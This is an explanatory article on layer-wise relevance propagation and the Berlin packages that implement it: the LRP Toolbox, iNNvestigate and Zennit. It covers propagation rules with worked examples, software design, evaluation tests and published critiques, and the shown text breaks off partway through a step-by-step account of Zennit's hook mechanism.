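# The LRP Toolbox, iNNvestigate and Zennit: Berlin software for relevance-based explanation of neural networks

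## Layer-wise relevance propagation and the LRP Toolbox, from 2015

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a neural network. It takes the score that the network computed for a class, such as "horse", and passes that score backwards through the layers until every input feature, typically a pixel, holds a share of it. LRP is one of many attribution methods, which assign importance scores to the input features behind one prediction. A group centred on Technische Universität Berlin (TU Berlin) and the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) published LRP in July 2015. Three open-source packages from Berlin then made it usable by others: the LRP Toolbox (2016), iNNvestigate (2019) and Zennit, which its developers described in a 2021 preprint and a January 2026 journal paper.

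### Relevance and conservation

A neural network is a stack of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. A common activation function, the rectifier or ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training sets the weights, and an image classifier may have millions of them. Anyone can print them out, but nobody can tell just by reading them why the network labelled a particular photograph a horse. The label might have depended on the animal, the rider or the fence behind them.

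Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treated this as a problem of decomposition. Their classifier returns a number f(x) for an image x, and a positive number means that the class is present. They looked for one number per pixel, R_d for pixel d, such that

$$f(x) \approx \sum_d R_d$$

R_d is the relevance of the pixel. Positive relevance is evidence for the class and negative relevance is evidence against it. A heatmap shows the relevances as colours over the image.

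LRP reaches the pixels one layer at a time. The output neuron starts with a relevance equal to the score. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that fed it during the prediction, and a neuron that receives portions from several others adds them up. If every neuron hands on exactly what it received, the total stays the same from the output to the pixels:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j = \sum_i R_i = \dots = \sum_d R_d$$

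This requirement is called conservation. It doesn't specify how a neuron should divide its relevance, and some divisions that satisfy it are useless. For example, a neuron with inputs 2 and 1, weights 3 and −2, and no bias has weighted inputs of 6 and −2, so its output is 4. If its relevance is also 4, splitting that relevance in proportion to the absolute values of the weighted inputs gives 3 and 1. These sum to 4, but the second input, which lowered the output, now counts as evidence for the class. Bach and colleagues used a linear classifier with this flaw to show that conservation also needs a sensible rule for dividing relevance.

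### Three propagation rules

A propagation rule is the formula by which a layer divides relevance among its inputs. Write a_i for the output of a neuron i in the lower layer and w_ij for the weight that connects it to neuron j above. The contribution of i to j is z_ij = a_i w_ij, and z_j is the sum of all contributions to j plus the bias b_j. The simplest rule, LRP-0, gives each input the fraction of the relevance that matches its fraction of the sum:

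$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

For the example neuron this yields 6/4 × 4 = 6 and −2/4 × 4 = −2. Each input's relevance now has the same sign as its contribution to the neuron's output. The activation function does not appear in the formula, so the rule needs no derivative and works for activation functions that have none. A bias, however, takes a share of the relevance. With a bias of 1, the neuron's output would be 5. If its relevance were also 5, the inputs would still get 6 and −2, and the remaining 1 would go to the bias. Bach and colleagues note that this remainder can be spread over the inputs if necessary.

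LRP-0 has a numerical weakness. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, z_j is close to zero and the shares can grow without limit. LRP-ε adds a small stabiliser ε to the denominator, with the same sign as z_j:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_j)} R_j$$

However, the stabiliser absorbs some of the relevance, and a very large ε absorbs all of it. With ε = 1, far larger than usual for a sum of this size, the example neuron passes on 6/5 × 4 = 4.8 and −2/5 × 4 = −1.6. These add up to 3.2, so the stabiliser has absorbed 0.8.

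LRP-αβ avoids that loss by handling positive and negative contributions separately. With the superscripts + and − marking the positive and negative parts, the rule is

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \left( \alpha \frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{z_j^{+}} - \beta \frac{z_{ij}^{-}}{z_j^{-}} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1,\ \beta \ge 0$$

The user chooses how much weight to give opposing evidence. With α = 2 and β = 1, the example inputs get relevance scores of 8 and −4. With α = 1 and β = 0, the rule drops negative contributions, and the inputs get 4 and 0.

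| Rule | Input 2, weight 3 | Input 1, weight −2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | 4.8 | −1.6 | 3.2 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | 8 | −4 | 4 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 1, β = 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The notation varies between papers, which can cause errors. Bach and colleagues put a plus sign between the two terms and required α + β = 1, which makes their β negative. Their α = 2, β = −1 is α = 2, β = 1 here. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026), the journal paper on Zennit, prints the minus sign together with the condition α + β = 1, and lists α = 2, β = −1 among the common settings. A programmer who used that combination as printed would assign 8 and 4 to the example inputs, a total of 12, when the neuron had only 4 to distribute.

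### How much the rule matters

The same neuron with the same inputs has four different explanations, and in one of them the second input plays no part. In a deep network, these differences pass from layer to layer. A paper that reports using LRP is therefore incomplete unless it gives the rule and its parameters, and people using software that offers only one rule cannot choose another. Some users choose parameter values far from the common ones. *Patch individual filter layers in CNNs to harness the spatial homogeneity*, a neuroimaging paper, set β = 4 because it worked well in practice. This makes α = 5, which would give the example neuron's inputs relevances of 20 and −16.

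Rules can be compared by measurement as well as by eye. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) explains the reasoning behind the usual test, which is that if a heatmap correctly marks the pixels that mattered, destroying them should make the score fall quickly. In *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016) replaced pixels with random colours, the most relevant first, and measured the area under the falling curve of the score, where a smaller area is better. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the area was 37.10 for LRP-ε with ε = 0.01 and 56.13 for LRP-αβ with α = 2, β = 1. They also tested 5,000 images each from ImageNet and MIT Places, two large photograph collections. With their own treatment of the normalisation layers, the ranking was the same on both: ε = 1 came first,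 followed by ε = 0.01, ε = 100, α = 2 with β = 1, and last α = 1 with β = 0.

That ranking holds when one rule is applied to the whole network. Anders and colleagues write that this early practice gave worse explanations, and that developers now use different rules in different layers. Such a combination is called a composite and is central to Zennit. Anders and colleagues also criticize using LRP-0 alone, because it is equivalent to multiplying each input by its gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that input. Gradients in deep networks are often noisy, which makes the heatmaps noisy too.

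Sensitivity analysis, an older approach, uses the gradient without the multiplication. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) explains the difference with a linear model. Sensitivity analysis scores each pixel by its squared weight, so the two example inputs score 9 and 4 regardless of their values. If the first input were 0, it would still score 9 despite contributing nothing, whereas LRP would give it 0. Sensitivity analysis measures what would change the network's score, while LRP divides up the score itself. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), Samek, Binder and colleagues used the pixel-replacement test and found that LRP heatmaps located the important pixels better than sensitivity analysis or deconvolution, another early visualisation method. Several of them had also invented LRP,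 so the evaluation was not independent.

The experiments in the 2015 paper relied mostly on looking at heatmaps. Bach and colleagues covered neural networks and an older kind of image classifier, the bag-of-words model, which counts recurring local patterns. A classifier that had learned to tell polygons from circles gave positive relevance to pixels near polygons and negative relevance to pixels near circles, though its training labels contained no positions. Heatmaps for photographs of aeroplanes suggested weaknesses in the model, since blue sky seemed to count in favour of "aeroplane" and the tails of the planes consistently received negative scores. The paper also applied LRP to an existing network for the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet competition. This required no retraining, so the method could become a tool for other people's models.

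### The people and the institutions

Sebastian Bach, the 2015 paper's first author, was affiliated with Fraunhofer HHI and TU Berlin, as was Wojciech Samek. Bach is his birth name, and he later published as Sebastian Lapuschkin. Grégoire Montavon and Klaus-Robert Müller worked in TU Berlin's machine learning group, Alexander Binder divided his time between that group and the Singapore University of Technology and Design, and Frederick Klauschen was at the Charité hospital in Berlin. The federal research ministry's grant for the Berlin Big Data Center partly funded Müller, and the toolbox paper acknowledges the same grant. BIFOLD, the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data, is among the affiliations on the 2026 paper but came after the toolbox.

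### Three implementations in one toolbox

Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues (2016) presented the software in a five-page paper, *The LRP Toolbox for Artificial Neural Networks*, in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The toolbox contained three implementations of LRP, in Matlab, in Python, and in C++ inside a modified version of Caffe, then an established framework for building and running neural networks.

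Caffe was attractive for its trained networks, which researchers shared through a collection called the Model Zoo. The toolbox worked immediately with three families of them: the reference network distributed with Caffe, Google's GoogLeNet, and the VGG networks that Chatfield and colleagues had published in 2014. Users could therefore obtain heatmaps for their own photographs from a leading image classifier without training a network.

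C++ was also an obstacle, because many scientists did not know the language and would have struggled to change a propagation rule. Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote the Matlab and Python versions for these scientists, in languages that were common in undergraduate courses. They wrote this code to be readable and described it as a playing field for getting to know the algorithm. Both versions also needed fewer external libraries, which helped on university machines where users could not freely install software, and they ran on Windows as well as Linux and Apple computers.

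To use the Python or Matlab version, the user supplied a trained model and some data, as plain text or in the two languages' usual file formats, and ran an editable demonstration script. The Caffe version took a configuration file and a list in which each line gave the path to an image and the number of the class to explain. Because the user chose the class, the software could also compute the evidence for a class the network had not predicted, such as "dog" for a picture of a wolf. Every version produced a relevance score for each input dimension, which could be drawn as a heatmap.

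The team released the code under the two-clause BSD licence, which allows anyone to use, change and redistribute it, even in commercial products, as long as they keep the copyright notice. They pointed out that people could now use it to explain networks from finished projects. By 2017, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* listed an integration with Google's TensorFlow framework as well as the one for Caffe.

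The Caffe version was a modified copy of the framework as it stood on 3 October 2015. Someone had to merge in Caffe's later improvements, and without those updates the copy became more outdated over time. A network that depended on a newer feature it lacked would not run.

The Python and Matlab versions had a different limitation. Users had to rebuild their trained networks from the toolbox's own layers, because these versions did not attach to the framework used for training. A copy of the Python code preserved in another project has modules for fully connected, convolutional and flattening layers, for maximum and sum pooling, and for the rectifier, hyperbolic tangent and softmax functions. These are enough for a classic image network. For any other type of layer, users had to write both the layer and its propagation rule.

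### What others did with it

That surviving copy belongs to DeepImportance, a tool for testing neural networks. To rebuild a network from Keras, a popular Python library, DeepImportance writes it to a text file and reads the file back into the toolbox's layers. It then removes the final softmax function before computing relevance. It uses LRP-0 by default, with LRP-ε and LRP-αβ as options, and comments in the code give the equation numbers from the 2015 paper.

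Software engineers judge a set of tests by its coverage, such as the share of a program's statements that the tests execute. A neural network has no comparable statements to count, and earlier substitutes counted neurons whose activation passed a threshold, whether or not those neurons affected the answer. In *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) used LRP to choose which neurons to measure coverage on, rather than to produce heatmaps. They ran the training images through the network, added up the relevance each neuron received, and kept the six to twelve highest-ranking neurons in the layer before the output. They then grouped each neuron's activation values into a few clusters. Coverage is the share of all possible combinations of these clusters that a test set triggers.

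To check the choice of neurons, the team altered the most relevant pixels of each test image and measured how much the neurons' activations changed. In LeNet-5, a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, the activations of the chosen neurons changed by 4.18 on average, compared with 0.93 for randomly picked neurons. In Dave-2, a steering network from Nvidia, the figures were 2.83 and 1.16. These differences are large, but the test is partly circular because LRP selected both the pixels and the neurons. The effect on coverage was small. For LeNet-4 and six neurons, coverage reached 65.8% when the team added images with noise on the relevant pixels, compared with 64.2% for noise on random pixels.

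Jolly, Iwana and colleagues, at the University of Kaiserslautern and Kyushu University, cite the toolbox in *How do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Design?* (2018). They trained networks to recognise a book's genre from its cover, using 57,000 covers in 30 genres, and explained the predictions with α = 2, β = 1. The relevance was on the players for sports books and on the cars and motorbikes for transport books. Covers of test-preparation books often show people, but there the relevance was on the large lettering.

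To go beyond hand-picked examples, Jolly and colleagues ran an object detector over the covers and summed the relevance inside each detected box. This is a good use of conservation, because relevances that sum to a score can also be summed over a region. People had high average relevance on romance and thriller covers and very little on test-preparation covers. The detector was less reliable than the sums, because it was trained on ordinary photographs and sometimes mistook a plain cover for a bottle or a television.

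In sports science, *Explaining the differences of gait patterns between high and low-mileage runners* (Xu, Quan and colleagues, 2022) computed relevance with Matlab scripts modelled on the toolbox. The network used the angles and turning forces at three joints to distinguish people who run more than 32 kilometres a week from people who run less than 25, with 95% accuracy. The ankle received 43% of the relevance, the knee 36% and the hip 21%. These are shares of absolute relevance, ignoring sign, so they indicate which joints the network relied on but not which group of runners a given movement pointed to. The researchers also stress the early part of the stance phase, the time the foot is on the ground. The evidence for this is weaker, because the first 47% of the phase held 52.5% of the relevance, only slightly more than an even spread would give.

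It is hard to say how many others used the toolbox, because papers do not always distinguish between the Berlin packages. For example, *Explaining decisions of deep neural networks used for fish age prediction* gives the toolbox's web address for its software but credits a Keras implementation by Alber and colleagues, a description that fits iNNvestigate better.

Caffe reached the end of its life cycle in 2018, and Anders and colleagues report that the toolbox, too, is no longer actively maintained.

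## iNNvestigate: many explanation methods behind one interface, 2018 to 2025

By 2018 there were many methods for explaining a prediction, but no convenient way to compare them. Several inventors had released code, but usually for one method and one framework. The fast version of the LRP Toolbox ran on Caffe, for example, while LIME, a method that fits a simple model around each prediction, came with code based on scikit-learn. Other methods had no reference implementation, so anyone who wanted to test them had to implement them first.

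In *iNNvestigate Neural Networks!*, Alber, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) presented a Python library that offers about ten explanation methods through one interface. They argued that theory could not settle which method was best, so researchers would have to compare them on real networks. Maximilian Alber worked in TU Berlin's machine learning group, and his co-authors included four of the LRP Toolbox's five authors. The team submitted the paper in August 2018 and published the first installable package in March 2019.

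### From a trained model to a heatmap

The user passes a trained Keras model and the name of a method to `create_analyzer`, which returns an analyzer object. For the few methods that must first learn from the training data, the user calls `fit`. The user then calls `analyze` on new inputs, which returns an array of the same shape. Switching methods usually means changing only the name.

*Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (Alber, 2019) compares iNNvestigate with the LRP Toolbox, which requires a file describing the network. iNNvestigate works on the model in memory, so a researcher can train a network and run several explanation methods on it in one program. Its interface is modelled on scikit-learn's, which many Python users already knew.

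The library covered these methods:

| Method | How it computes its result |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Takes the derivative of the score with respect to each input |
| Input × gradient | Multiplies that derivative by the input |
| SmoothGrad | Averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input |
| Integrated Gradients | Adds up gradients between a reference image and the input, then multiplies by the difference between the two |
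| Deconvnet | Removes negative values from the backward signal at each ReLU, instead of using the ReLU's derivative |
| Guided Backprop | Removes negative values and also uses the ReLU's derivative |
| Deep Taylor | Approximates each neuron by a linear function; in the inner layers of a ReLU network this passes on positive contributions only |
| LRP | Divides relevance by LRP-0, LRP-ε or LRP-αβ |
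| PatternNet | Runs the gradient computation with learned patterns in place of the weights |
| PatternAttribution | Runs it with the weights multiplied by those patterns |

### One backward pass for every method

All of these methods work back from the output to the input, but they differ in what they do at particular layers. Alber therefore split the software into two parts. A shared backend takes the network apart, visits the layers in the right order and passes values between them. The code for each method contains only backward mappings and the conditions that determine which layers each mapping applies to. A backward mapping is a function that turns the values arriving at a layer's output into values for its inputs. Where a method supplies no mapping, the backend uses the ordinary derivative.

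To implement Guided Backprop, the developer writes only one mapping, which sets negative backward values to zero before taking the derivative, and applies it to every layer with a ReLU. To use LRP-ε in fully connected layers and LRP-αβ in convolutional ones, the developer registers two mappings with two conditions. PatternAttribution reuses PatternNet and changes only the numbers that replace the weights.

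Automatic differentiation, which frameworks use to compute gradients, also saves work. Papers often define a propagation rule only for fully connected layers, and a programmer would otherwise have to rewrite it for each type of convolution. Alber's code for the rule with α = 1 and β = 0 copies the layer, sets the copy's negative weights to zero, and drops its bias and activation function. It runs the inputs through the copy, divides the incoming relevance by the result, has TensorFlow pass the quotient back as if it were a gradient, and multiplies by the inputs. The same few lines work for any type of convolution. For the example neuron with inputs 2 and 1, weights 3 and −2 and relevance 4, the copy has weights 3 and 0 and outputs 6. The quotient is 4/6, the backward step gives 2 and 0, and multiplying by the inputs gives 4 and 0, as the formula requires.

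Wrappers add steps around an existing explanation method. The smoothing wrapper adds random noise to copies of an input, runs any chosen analyzer on each copy and averages the results. Using it with the gradient analyzer produces SmoothGrad.

The shared backend was also fast. Alber timed three methods on 512 images with VGG16, a widely used image classifier. On the same processor, iNNvestigate ran 27 to 29 times faster than the toolbox's Caffe version. With a graphics card it ran 426 to 510 times faster, but part of that speedup came from the hardware, because the toolbox ran only on the processor. iNNvestigate's setup took two to three times as long, but its faster processing made up for this after a few images.

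### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

iNNvestigate contained the first reference implementation of two methods from the same Berlin group and Google Brain. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, began with a case in which LRP misleads. Suppose that one input contains a signal plus noise, and a second input contains only the noise. A linear model recovers the signal by subtracting the second input from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 2, the inputs are 3 and 2 and the output is 1. LRP-0 assigns them 3 and −2, although the second input holds no information about the signal. Its weight is there to cancel the noise, which Kindermans and colleagues call the distractor.

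The weights alone cannot reveal which part of the input is signal, so both methods learn it from data. For a neuron with inputs x and output y, they estimate a pattern a, the direction in which the inputs vary along with the output. For a purely linear neuron this is

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[x, y]}{\sigma_y^2}$$

where cov is the covariance and σ² the variance. For a neuron with a ReLU, they estimate separate patterns for positive and negative sums. PatternNet sends the output back along the patterns and produces an image of the signal that the network detected. PatternAttribution multiplies the patterns by the weights and produces a share of the score for each input. In the example the pattern is (1, 0), so the inputs get 1 and 0.

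Kindermans and colleagues needed three to four hours on four graphics cards to learn the patterns for VGG16 from half of ImageNet's training images. Alber and colleagues report that iNNvestigate can learn patterns on ImageNet in less than an hour on one card. After that, each explanation takes about as much computation as a gradient. In a test that replaced image patches with their average colour, the patterns for ReLU neurons made the network's confidence fall fastest by a wide margin. The simpler linear patterns did worse than LRP-0, so how a method treats the ReLU matters a great deal.

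### What the side-by-side comparisons show

Because the methods make different assumptions and serve different purposes, Alber and colleagues use the neutral word "analyzing" rather than "explaining" or "interpreting", and leave the interpretation to the user.

The iNNvestigate paper's main illustration applies ten methods to one photograph of a baseball, using VGG16, InceptionV3, ResNet50 and NASNet. All four networks classified the baseball correctly, with probabilities of 0.54, 0.59, 0.44 and 0.94. Some cells of the grid are blank because the method did not support the network's architecture. Any network that can be trained by gradient descent has a gradient, but a propagation method needs a suitable mapping for every type of layer. NASNet is especially difficult because its building blocks, which were designed by an automated search, are far more complex than VGG16's simple stack of layers.

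Alber's chapter repeats the exercise and finds that one method can give very different heatmaps for different networks. The methods also seem to disagree more as the networks become more complex. This could mean that the networks rely on different evidence or that the methods work poorly on complicated architectures, and the heatmaps don't show which. The software can also treat a convolution and the normalization after it as two layers or merge them into one, and Alber writes that nobody knew how much this choice affected the results.

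Agreement between methods is only slightly more informative. When a network misread a handwritten 3 as a 2, several methods indicated that the top stroke counted towards 2 and the left stroke against 3. Alber finds this plausible but calls it a presumption that depends on a "leap of faith" in the methods. The methods also share much of their computation, so they could share errors.

Alber got firmer results by using the library more systematically, computing LRP heatmaps for ImageNet's validation images and comparing the attribution inside the box around each labelled object with the attribution outside it. The ratio of inside to outside attribution was lowest for the class "basketball". VGG16 recognized basketball scenes without relying much on the ball, and it labelled a basketball photographed without a sports scene as a ping-pong ball. That mistake supports the heatmaps, because one would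 expect it from a network that had learned the scene rather than the object.

### Perturbation analysis

iNNvestigate also includes a way to score heatmaps without looking at them. Perturbation analysis, or pixel flipping, is the region-based form of the pixel-replacement test described above. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, it works as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap for the class that the network predicts.
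2. Divide the image into squares of 9 × 9 pixels and rank them by relevance.
3. Replace the most relevant square with random colours and record the new score.
4. Do the same with the next square, leaving the earlier ones changed, until 100 squares are gone. These cover 15.7% of the image.
5. Average the loss of score over all steps and images.

With f for the score, x⁽ᵏ⁾ for the image after k replacements and L for the number of replacements, the result for one image is

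$$\frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right)$$

A larger value is better. If two replacements lower the score from 10 to 6 and then to 4, the value is (0 + 4 + 6)/3, or about 3.3. If the replacements follow a different heatmap and lower the score from 10 to 9 and then to 4, the value is about 2.3, because the important square was replaced later.

Samek and colleagues repeated the random replacements ten times on 5,040 images from each of three collections. On one of them, SUN397, heatmaps from sensitivity analysis did worse than a random ordering of the squares. The network had been trained on a different collection, and the team suggests that its gradients were unreliable on images unlike those in its training data. The test has a similar weakness, because photographs with squares of coloured noise also differ from the training images. The score may therefore fall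 partly because the altered image is unusual.

### The case against positive-only rules

Outside researchers also used the library, including a team at Freie Universität Berlin that used it to criticize many of its methods. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, counted 1,302 stars and 234 forks (copies) of the code on GitHub by September 2025, though these counts measure interest more than scientific use.

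*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) examined methods that replace the gradient with their own backward rules and found that most of the resulting heatmaps hardly depend on the network's later layers. This is a serious defect because the last layer decides between the classes.

Sixt and colleagues' argument is clearest for the rule with α = 1 and β = 0, which passes on only positive contributions. Each layer then multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, which mixes the neurons' relevances. Suppose two neurons in each layer pass 60% of their relevance to the neuron directly below and 40% to its neighbour. If class A starts with all its relevance on the first neuron, the split is 0.6 and 0.4 after one layer, 0.52 and 0.48 after two, and 0.504 and 0.496 after three. Class B starts on the second neuron and ends with 0.496 and 0.504, so the two heatmaps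 are almost identical. They proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The choice of class can then change only the heatmap's overall strength or sign.

They tested this on VGG16, ResNet50 and a small network trained on CIFAR-10, using 200 images per network. They took the methods from iNNvestigate and DeepLIFT's own package and added support for ResNet50's skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged.

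In one experiment they compared the heatmap for the correct class with the heatmap for a random class, using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. The affected methods scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. In another experiment they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting from the last layer and working backwards, and the methods fell into the same two groups. They also started the backward pass from pairs of random relevance vectors and measured how closely the vectors aligned as they passed back through the layers. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, reached at least 0.99 for every modified rule except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT.

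LRP-αβ still converged with the common setting α = 2, β = 1, even though this setting allows some negative relevance. With α = 5, β = 4, the unusual setting used in the neuroimaging paper mentioned earlier, it converged less strongly on VGG16 but still considerably on ResNet50. Sixt and colleagues also tried composites with LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and LRP-αβ in the convolutional ones. With these, changing the late layers of VGG16 made some regions brighter or darker but did not change the fine detail within them, and the problem remained on ResNet50.

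The study also supports the original argument for reference implementations. While checking an influential earlier paper on randomization tests, Sixt and colleagues confirmed a bug in its Guided Backprop code.

### The reply on randomization tests

Binder, Weber and colleagues, who included several of LRP's inventors, defended LRP in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) by questioning the test that randomizes a network's weights. They worked with PyTorch models, which iNNvestigate does not support.

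The study began with two tests that gave contradictory results. On 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks, the first test randomized the networks' weights, and Guided Backprop did poorly while the gradient and Integrated Gradients did well. The second test blurred the most relevant parts of the image, and Guided Backprop and several variants of LRP clearly beat the gradient methods.

Binder and colleagues trace part of this gap to noise. Heatmaps do well on the randomization test if they change when the weights change, and a heatmap of pure noise changes every time. Noisy gradients therefore do well because of their noise rather than the quality of their explanations.

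Randomization also leaves some of the network's computation intact. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of grass, changing the later layers can't make it relevant. When the team randomized one late layer of a ResNet, the scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the old ones, because information still flowed through the skip connection. Strongly active neurons also tend to stay important under random weights. By the team's formula, if one group of neurons is ten times as active as another group of the same size, the less active group has about a 3% chance of contributing more. A faithful heatmap should therefore keep some of its structure after randomization.

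These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their heatmaps change. Binder and colleagues accept that randomizing a model should affect its explanation, but recommend the test only as a yes-or-no check. However, their argument does not answer the main objection to positive-only rules. Sixt and colleagues also compared two classes in an intact network and traced random relevance vectors through it, without changing any weights. Someone who wants to know why a network chose one class over another should not use α = 1, β = 0 throughout the network.

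The argument has continued. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that modified backward rules show which information in the input the network used, rather than scoring the inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists these rules among the choices that commonly lead to failed sanity checks, with Guided Backprop as its example.

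### The move to TensorFlow 2

iNNvestigate depended on Keras and TensorFlow, and it had to change when they did. The last version before 2.0 was tested with Python 3.6 and TensorFlow 1.12, according to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Adrian Hill, whose work had funding through BIFOLD, wrote most of the update to TensorFlow 2.

Version 2.0 dropped PatternNet, one of the two methods for which the library had been the reference implementation. A request on GitHub from August 2022 to bring PatternAttribution to version 2.0 was still open in early 2024. iNNvestigate also still needs a graph of the whole computation, which TensorFlow 1 built before running it. TensorFlow 2 normally runs each operation immediately, which is called eager execution, so users must switch this off for the whole program.

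Other requests and bug reports stayed open. A 2022 report describes errors with batch normalization, a standard component of modern image networks. A January 2024 report describes negative relevance in a ResNet under the rule α = 1, β = 0, which should pass on only positive contributions.

In September 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed version 2.1.2 as the latest release. That version came out on 12 October 2023 and added support for TensorFlow 2.14. The repository had last changed in April 2025 and had 61 open issues. An automated check on 11 August 2025 found no commits or issue activity in the previous 90 days. One of the oldest open requests, from August 2020, was for PyTorch support and was labelled "maybe".

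## Zennit: relevance propagation in PyTorch, 2020 to 2026

PyTorch had become a popular framework for building neural networks, but Anders and colleagues knew of no complete implementation of LRP for it. They wrote Zennit to provide one. The name stands for "Zennit explains neural networks in torch".

It had also become good practice to use composites rather than a single propagation rule. Anders and colleagues judged that new rules and composites were laborious to write in iNNvestigate, so they designed Zennit around both.

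### The evidence for composites

By 2019, many papers used much the same composite, with LRP-ε or LRP-0 in the fully connected layers near the output, LRP-αβ in the convolutional layers below them, and often a special rule for the first layer. Researchers had justified this combination only by looking at heatmaps. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, set out to measure whether it helped.

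In a photograph of a dog and a cat, LRP-0 and LRP-αβ each marked much the same areas for "Bernese mountain dog" as for "tiger cat" when used as the only rule throughout the network, while the composites separated the two animals.

To test this on many images, Kohlbrenner and colleagues used photographs in which people had drawn a box around each object. They measured the share of positive relevance inside the box, μ, and a version that corrects for the size of the box:

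$$\mu = \frac{R_{\text{in}}}{R_{\text{tot}}}, \qquad \mu_w = \mu \cdot \frac{S_{\text{tot}}}{S_{\text{in}}}$$

R_in and R_tot are the positive relevance in the box and in the whole image, and S_in and S_tot are the areas of the box and the image. If a box covers a quarter of the image and holds 60% of the positive relevance, μ is 0.6 and μ_w is 2.4. If relevance were spread evenly over the image, μ would be 0.25 and μ_w would be 1.

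Kohlbrenner and colleagues used both of the older Berlin packages. They explained VGG16's outputs for 50,000 ImageNet photographs with iNNvestigate, and those of CaffeNet, an older network, for about 10,000 PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs with the LRP Toolbox. Because some of the PASCAL photographs showed several kinds of object, they gave about 15,000 measurements. The team concluded that composites located objects and distinguished between classes better than uniform rules did.

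This conclusion assumes that the networks relied on the objects. The team tested this assumption by covering either the object or the background with average colours, and covering the object lowered the score more. The assumption holds on average but not for every class. Alber had found that VGG16 recognized basketball scenes without relying much on the ball, so an accurate heatmap for such a class would get a poor μ.

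*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) provides further evidence against LRP-ε, from a test that keeps the most relevant pixels instead of destroying them. When a quarter of the pixels were kept, accuracy was only about 2.5% for LRP-ε, the worst of the LRP methods tested. But LRP-ε had beaten LRP-αβ in the 2016 pixel-replacement test, so the ranking of the rules depends on the test as well as on the network.

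### LRP-γ and the box rule

Zennit's best-known composite uses two rules that the toolbox paper did not have. The first, LRP-γ, increases positive weights before dividing the relevance. Leaving out the bias, the formula is

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i (w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^{+})}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} (w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^{+})} R_j$$

The earlier example neuron has inputs 2 and 1, weights 3 and −2 and relevance 4. With γ = 1, the weights become 6 and −2, and the contributions become 12 and −2. These sum to 10, so the inputs get relevance 12/10 × 4 = 4.8 and −2/10 × 4 = −0.8.

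| γ | Input 2, weight 3 | Input 1, weight −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as LRP-0) | 6 | −2 |
| 0.25 (Zennit's default) | 5.45 | −1.45 |
| 1 | 4.8 | −0.8 |
| Towards infinity (same as α = 1, β = 0) | 4 | 0 |

According to *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021), a larger γ makes explanations more robust, especially in the lower layers, and brings them closer to Shapley values, the standard game-theory method for dividing a result among its contributors. But a very large γ turns LRP-γ into the positive-only rule that Sixt and colleagues criticized, so the choice of γ is a compromise between reducing noise and staying sensitive to the class.

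The second rule, the box rule, is for the first layer, where the inputs are pixels with a known minimum l and maximum h:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^{+} - h_i w_{ij}^{-}}{\sum_{i'} \left( x_{i'} w_{i'j} - l_{i'} w_{i'j}^{+} - h_{i'} w_{i'j}^{-} \right)} R_j$$

The rule compares each pixel with the value that would have lowered the neuron's output the most, which is the minimum for a positive weight and the maximum for a negative weight. If the example inputs can range from 0 to 4, the numerators are (2 − 0) × 3 = 6 and (1 − 4) × (−2) = 6, so each input gets a relevance of 2. The second input now gets positive relevance because it could have lowered the output much further than it did.

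The user has to supply the bounds. Raw pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, but many networks expect rescaled images, and the user then has to rescale the bounds in the same way.

### How Zennit replaces the gradient

PyTorch builds networks from modules, such as a convolution or a ReLU, and computes gradients by passing values backwards through them. It also lets programmers attach hooks, functions that run when data or gradients pass through a module. Anders and colleagues use hooks to replace the gradient with relevance. For LRP-γ with γ = 1, the example neuron goes through these steps:

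1. During the prediction, Zennit inserts an identity function, which returns its input unchanged, just before the layer.
2. On the way back, a hook at the layer's output stores the incoming relevance, 4.
3. A hook at the identity function runs the layer again with the modified weights, 6 and −2, and gets 10.
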